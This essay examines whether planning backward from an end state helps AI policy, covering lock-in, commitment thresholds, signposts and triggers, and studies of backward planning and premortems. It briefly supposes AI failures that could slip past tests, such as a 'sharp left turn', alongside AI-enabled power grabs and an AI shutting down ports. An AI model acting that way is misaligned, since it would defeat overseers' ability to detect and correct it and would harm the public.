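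The decisive choice could come well before any of this technology exists. MacAskill imagines a government that can secure its power for only ten years, but uses those years to become secure for the next twenty, and those twenty to become secure for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This strategy works only if the government's position keeps improving. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the government will eventually fall, but if that chance starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

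MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. If the future now had an even chance of being either excellent or worthless, a fall of this size would be like learning enough to put the odds at about 79 to 21. Much would remain uncertain, but the change would be large enough to matter for planning.

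He also argues that extinction is less special than people think. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If all life on Earth ended, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about even. Someone who works to prevent extinction is therefore mostly influencing who lives here, and has to believe that human civilisation would be at least roughly as good as its replacements. If she makes that judgment, she can't easily refuse to compare different human futures on the grounds that they are unpredictable.

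The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people can foresee which early choices make the future better. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the case for lasting effects surprisingly strong but sees no evidence that their value is predictable. A change can narrow the range of possible futures without raising the average. Immortality, for instance, would preserve kind rulers as well as cruel ones. MacAskill is pessimistic about dictators because he thinks they are more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because they needn't listen to anyone who disagrees. That seems enough to justify opposing a world dictatorship, but it helps much less in choosing between two sensible rules for dividing up space. Forethought admits that nobody has thoroughly vetted the actions it proposes.

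The argument also does not justify full commitment to an end state. MacAskill himself thinks committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. Path dependence gives planners a reason to find out which end states an action would rule out, and to avoid ruling out good ones, which is why MacAskill aims for viatopia.

Backward planners could also cause a lock-in themselves. Forethought observes that people have a reason to stay in power to protect whatever they value, and that leaving the future open can even seem reckless to them if a fascist regime might one day take over. A planner who is sure of her end state will feel this pull toward keeping power more strongly than most, so she has a particular reason to want limits on her own power.

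### When to commit

In an example with invented numbers, a foundation has money for one programme. It could commit to one end state, such as a permanent treaty on AI, and fund everything that end state requires. If the treaty is the right end, this succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If it isn't, the money achieves nothing. The foundation could instead fund general capacity, such as skilled officials and trusted institutions, which leads to a good outcome 40 per cent of the time whichever end is right.

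Let *p* be the probability that the foundation has chosen the right end. Commitment is worth 0.6*p* and general capacity is worth 0.4, so the foundation should commit only if

0.6*p* > 0.4, that is, if *p* > 2/3

At 50 per cent confidence, commitment succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and general capacity is clearly better. At 80 per cent, commitment succeeds 48 per cent of the time and is the better choice. The break-even point, two thirds, is a high level of confidence for any claim about what the world should look like in 2060, and few planners who work back from such a date say they are that confident.

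Each of the arguments above changes one of the numbers that determine the threshold. If parts of the committed plan would be useful elsewhere, so that the plan succeeds 20 per cent of the time even with the wrong end, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. This is Wentworth's reason for working on problems that many plans share. If a lock-in would make most general capacity useless, reducing its chance of success from 40 to 25 per cent, the threshold falls to about 42 per cent. The threshold also falls if people misjudge what counts as general capacity, as the example of the AI company's lead suggests they might. If commitment is less reliable over a long chain, and succeeds only half the time with the right end, the threshold rises to 80 per cent.

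The foundation may also be able to wait. Suppose that a few years of research will reveal which end is right, and that committing then would succeed 50 per cent of the time, rather than 60, because of the late start. Waiting is now worth 0.5, and committing at once is better only if the foundation is more than 83 per cent confident that it has chosen the right end. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that a lock-in will make success impossible before the research is done, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, and the threshold is back at two thirds.

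### Signposts and switching points

Waiting works only if people know what they are waiting for and can still act when they see it. This is hard for planners of flood defences, who don't know how fast the sea will rise and need many years to build a large barrier. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat set out a method for planning under these conditions.

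1. State the objectives, such as keeping the yearly chance of a flood below some limit.
2. For each possible measure, work out the conditions in which it would no longer meet the objectives. Raising a river wall might be enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, for instance.
3. List the measures people could switch to at that point, and the conditions in which those would fail in turn.
4. Draw the sequences as a map, rather like a map of an underground railway. Each line is a measure, and each interchange is a point where people can change to another.
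5. Choose the first measures, and any preparations that keep later lines open, such as reserving land for a barrier.
6. Choose signposts to monitor, and for each one a trigger value at which people must begin the switch.

London's flood planners use a similar approach in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. They improve the existing defences, keep several options open for the end of the century, and monitor ten indicators, including the sea level and the condition of the defences. They can wait to choose which option to build, but they must set a deadline for choosing.

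The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the work. If a measure fails at some limit, the signpost rises at a steady rate, and the next measure takes a known time to prepare, then

trigger = limit − rate × preparation time

Suppose governments must have inspection equipment ready by the time AI scores 100 on some measure of dangerous ability, and the equipment takes two years to build. If scores rise by 10 points a year, governments must start building when AI scores 80. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, they must start at 62. A government that still waited until 80 would have about a year to build the equipment.

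AI companies' safety thresholds already work partly like an adaptive pathway, since a score triggers new safeguards. A full pathway also shows which later measures each step keeps open or rules out. For example, a register of advanced chips keeps a halt to AI development possible, but only if somebody starts it before inspectors lose track of the chips. The planner works backward from several end states to find preparations with such deadlines, then uses measurements taken along the way to decide when to choose between the end states.

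People may still ignore a trigger or argue about whether they have reached it, as the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold shows. A flood planner can read the sea level from a gauge, and her city isn't competing with others to raise it. For AI, it would help if someone outside the companies took the measurement, and if someone were given the authority, before anyone knows which company will lose money, to act on it.

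Some dangers may have no signpost. The sharp left turn that Soares fears might not show up in any test beforehand, and a group that plans to seize power with AI will also try to hide its plans. In such cases people have to act before they have evidence or not at all, so they again face the foundation's problem of deciding how confident they need to be.

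## Evidence on whether planning backward helps

Project managers and teachers recommended backward planning long before anyone tested it. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) reported four experiments that they believed were the first on the subject. They tested whether working backward corrects the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to expect to finish a task earlier than they do, even though they know similar tasks have taken longer.

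### Planning direction and finishing times

In each experiment, Wiese and colleagues randomly assigned participants to plan from the last step to the first, from the first step to the last, or in no particular direction. Participants then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

| Participants | Task | Backward | Forward | No set direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 students | Get ready for an imaginary date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
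| 136 students | Write an imaginary 12-page paper in two weeks | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 147 students | Finish a real project due within a month | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 187 online workers | Finish a real project due within two weeks | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

Backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline in every study. They didn't expect the work itself to take longer, so they were probably allowing more time for interruptions and delays. The average effect was about 0.39 standard deviations, which means that a random backward planner would predict a later finish than a random participant from the other groups roughly 61 per cent of the time.

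In the last experiment, 125 people later reported that they had finished. Forward planners finished 1.9 days later than they predicted, people with no set direction 1.2 days later, and backward planners only 0.2 days later. Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning removed the bias by changing people's predictions, without changing when they finished. But among these 125 people, backward planners predicted finishing about 0.7 days later than the others and also finished about 0.7 days earlier. Neither difference alone is statistically significant, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better predictions. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who replied but hadn't finished, and their predictions may have been the worst.

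For AI policy, it matters more whether working backward reveals steps that people would otherwise miss, and the evidence that it does is weak. Backward planners listed about one extra step when preparing for the date, but the other three experiments found no significant difference. In three of the four experiments, backward planners felt that planning had given them more new insights. When Wiese and colleagues combined the experiments, they found that backward planners listed slightly more steps overall. However, the effects they list for the fourth experiment match those of the first almost digit for digit. This looks like a copying error, because the averages in the fourth experiment imply almost no difference in steps. Correcting it would hardly change the combined result for finishing times.

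### Motivation and distant goals

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, studied whether the direction of planning also affects how hard people try. They ran five studies with about 300 university students, according to KQED's *How reverse planning for goals can help students succeed in school*. Backward planners were more motivated than forward planners, had higher expectations of reaching their goal, felt less time pressure and performed better. The differences were larger when the goal was complicated to plan for.

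*Trying to Get Ahead?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, suggests that backward planners may be more motivated because they start from the goal and assume they succeeded, while people who start from the present have to think about what could stop them. This fits badly with the other experiments, since backward planners expected more obstacles than other people in two of the four. Both results could be right, because someone can expect to finish late and still feel sure of finishing. But if backward planners are more motivated because they assume success, a government should worry about how carefully they look for ways the plan could fail.

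Boulton (2019), in *Started from the future now we're here*, came closer to testing distant end states. She asked undergraduates to describe their ideal selves in the short or long term and to plan forward or backward. Across three studies, she found some evidence that backward planning increased motivation for short-term visions, but not for long-term ones. She called the findings relatively inconsistent and advised companies to be cautious about promoting such exercises. The gain in motivation may therefore disappear at the distances where planners most often recommend working backward.

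### Imagining that the plan has failed

A planner can also work backward from an imagined failure. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise, the premortem, in which a team starting a project assumes it has already failed and asks what did go wrong rather than what might. Team members first write down reasons for the failure on their own, including ones they would normally leave out to be polite. They then take turns reading their reasons aloud, and the manager uses the list to improve the plan.

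In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples. A military project was developing algorithms to help people plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to know a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

The premortem draws on an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) on "prospective hindsight", looking back on a future event as if it had already happened. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might occur. Collins points out that Klein reported this as a 30 per cent improvement in *correctly* identifying reasons. The experiment didn't measure that. Nobody assessed the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may have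 been bad.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the premortem itself. According to Collins, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons, did. When the students then suggested solutions, those who had done a premortem regained the most confidence. Reducing confidence is only an improvement if the students were overconfident, and we can't tell that from changes in confidence.

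In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed, others imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only imagining failure changed students' confidence significantly compared with the unrelated task. The sample is small, but the result suggests that someone who works back from a good end state should separately imagine her plan failing.

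The best evidence that premortems improve the content of plans comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks of adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo, so that it could explode near its target instead of only on contact. Experts judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding rare but potentially catastrophic risks that people had missed in the real case the exercise was based on. But there were at most 25 teams, so the result needs repeating.

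Teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in short field exercises when they had planned with a premortem than when they had used the standard military method, and they took no longer.

But people can find a problem without changing their plans. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that each spent a year making a computer game. In their premortems, the teams averaged 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs.

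### When detail makes a plan convincing

Backward planners also risk believing a plan because it makes a good story. In "Extensional versus intuitive reasoning" (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe asking professional forecasters in 1982 about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be broken off. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high. But the probability of both events can't be higher than the probability of a break in relations, because relations break off in every case where both events happen.

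Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Adding the invasion makes the story less probable, but it gives people a reason to expect the break in relations. Similarly, in a plan for AI, "the United States and China sign a treaty by 2032" may sound less likely than "an AI system shuts down several ports in 2029, and the frightened governments sign a treaty by 2032", although the second statement is only one way for the first to come true. Each precondition a planner adds can make her chain more convincing, even though it can't raise the probability that the whole chain happens.

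Writing out the steps doesn't reliably prevent this. Wiese and colleagues mention earlier research in which asking people for a detailed plan sometimes made their predictions more optimistic. A better-tested remedy is reference class forecasting, in which planners base predictions on the time or cost of similar past projects. It has reduced overruns in large construction projects. An official could use it to estimate how long new inspection equipment will take to build, but there are no past transitions to superintelligence to compare with.

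### Three Dutch projects, years later

Experiments that last an hour or a few weeks can't show whether a vision of 2040 affects what organisations do. Quist looked for such effects from three Dutch backcasting projects on food and farming, seven to ten years after they ended. *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011) is a later article on this research.

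The Novel Protein Foods project, which ran from 1993 to 1997, aimed to replace much of the meat people eat with non-animal protein. In lecture slides, Quist (2007) gives the goal as replacing 40 per cent of meat by 2040, and mentions 30 researchers and nine institutes. A large research programme followed. The dairy company Campina successfully launched a meat alternative, and a caterer and a food producer ran pilot projects. But the Ministry of Agriculture stopped funding the work, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important, and most large Dutch food companies hesitated to develop products.

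The land-use project, also from 1993 to 1997, looked for ways to combine farming with nature, recreation and water management. It led to a programme in the Winterswijk region. The province, the water board and the water company changed some of their practices, and parts of the project's approach entered regional plans. The household nutrition project, from 1998 to 2000, also produced visions and proposals for further work, but almost nothing came of them.

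| | Protein foods and land use | Household nutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Visions developed in the project | One each | Three |
| Support from senior people in the organisations involved | Yes | No |
| People who championed the vision | Two in each project | None |
| What participants contributed | Money and extra staff time as well as attendance | Only limited time to take part |
| Change in thinking | Shared by groups | Only in individuals |

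All three projects followed the steps of backcasting reasonably well, so the method alone doesn't explain the difference. Letting participants shape the vision wasn't enough either, since participants in the household project had a lot of influence. Outside events mattered too. A growing market for vegetarian food helped the protein project, while an outbreak of pig disease and conflicting European policies hindered the land-use project.

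Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The two successful projects had all the advantages, belonged to the same government programme, and had several more years to produce results. Quist had worked on a meat alternatives project in that programme and had himself run a backcasting project on household nutrition, so he wasn't an outside judge, although he reported the household project's failure openly.

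Even where a lot happened, Quist describes it as small-scale activity that might be a first step towards changing the whole system. The projects that continued kept the core of their vision and adapted the rest, which supports holding an end state loosely. But he didn't compare them with similar projects that had planned forward, so his research can't show that working backward caused the results. The successful projects mainly suggest that a shared picture of the future can help people organise, provided the work has funding and a powerful protector.

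### Applying the results to AI

None of these studies is about AI strategy, and there seems to be no direct test of backward planning in that field. The closest evidence is the AI Futures Project's account of learning through scenario scrutiny that its plan needed verification equipment. This is one example, reported by people who use the method, and nobody checked whether a group that planned differently would also have noticed this need.

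The results on finishing times probably carry over best, because governments also have equipment to build and laws to pass before a deadline. But Wiese and colleagues tested individuals and left open whether backward planning works in groups. They argue that it works by disrupting the familiar, idealised story people tell themselves about completing a task. Working backward may have less to correct in plans for superintelligence, because nobody has a familiar story about its arrival as students do about writing a paper.

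The experiments also had no opponents. A student planning an essay has no rival who reads the plan and looks for a way around it. The Dutch meat industry had its own interests, but it couldn't secretly build something that made the whole project irrelevant. Someone planning backward from a treaty has to predict how each government will respond to the others at every step, and none of these studies measured that skill.

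Because AI planners get no second attempt, they need a method that finds the one mistake that would cause a catastrophe. Backward planning could make people's predictions a day more accurate on average, which helps students, and still miss that mistake. The torpedo experiment is more relevant here than the experiments on planning direction because it measured whether teams found rare and serious risks. It therefore gives AI planners a better reason to hold a premortem than the other experiments give them to choose one direction of planning over the other.

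Governments may find even a premortem awkward. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems on national security strategy, warn that news of one could leak and reduce support for the strategy. Participants could also use it to weaken the strategy, or delay it while they try to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record, so later researchers have nothing to evaluate.

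### A possible experiment

Researchers could test backward planning on AI policy in a few months.

1. Recruit 300 people who work on technology policy and sort them into sets of three with similar experience. In each set, randomly assign one person to plan forward, one to plan backward, and one to plan backward and then hold a premortem alone.
2. Give everyone the same background papers, the same amount of time and the same problem. For example, the United States and China must be able to check each other's compliance with a limit on AI training by 2032, and participants have to decide what a government should fund in the next two years.
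3. Rewrite all the plans in chronological order and remove any wording that reveals how people made them.
4. Have expert reviewers agree on a list of preconditions in advance, such as a register of chips and legal authority for inspections. They should add valid ones that participants discover, and then count how many each plan leaves out. They should also count unnecessary steps, since someone could avoid omissions by listing everything.
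5. Ask another group to play a rival government and find the cheapest way to defeat each plan.

The time allowed should include the premortem, or people in that group might do better simply because they worked longer. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need about this many people in each:

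*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.4, about as large as the one on predicted finishing times, would require 98 people per group. If teams of four made the plans, the researchers would need 98 teams per group, or nearly 1,200 people in all. It would therefore make sense to start with individuals and test teams only if the first results are promising.

The hardest part is that the reviewers may not know the preconditions for a safe outcome either. Participants should therefore also plan for a historical problem, such as inspecting an earlier weapons programme, with the names and details disguised. Reviewers could then compare the plans with what inspectors eventually needed. Suppose backward planners left out fewer preconditions in the historical case but did no better against the simulated rival. Governments would then have a reason to use the method for building inspection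 equipment, but little reason to trust it for predicting what other governments will do.
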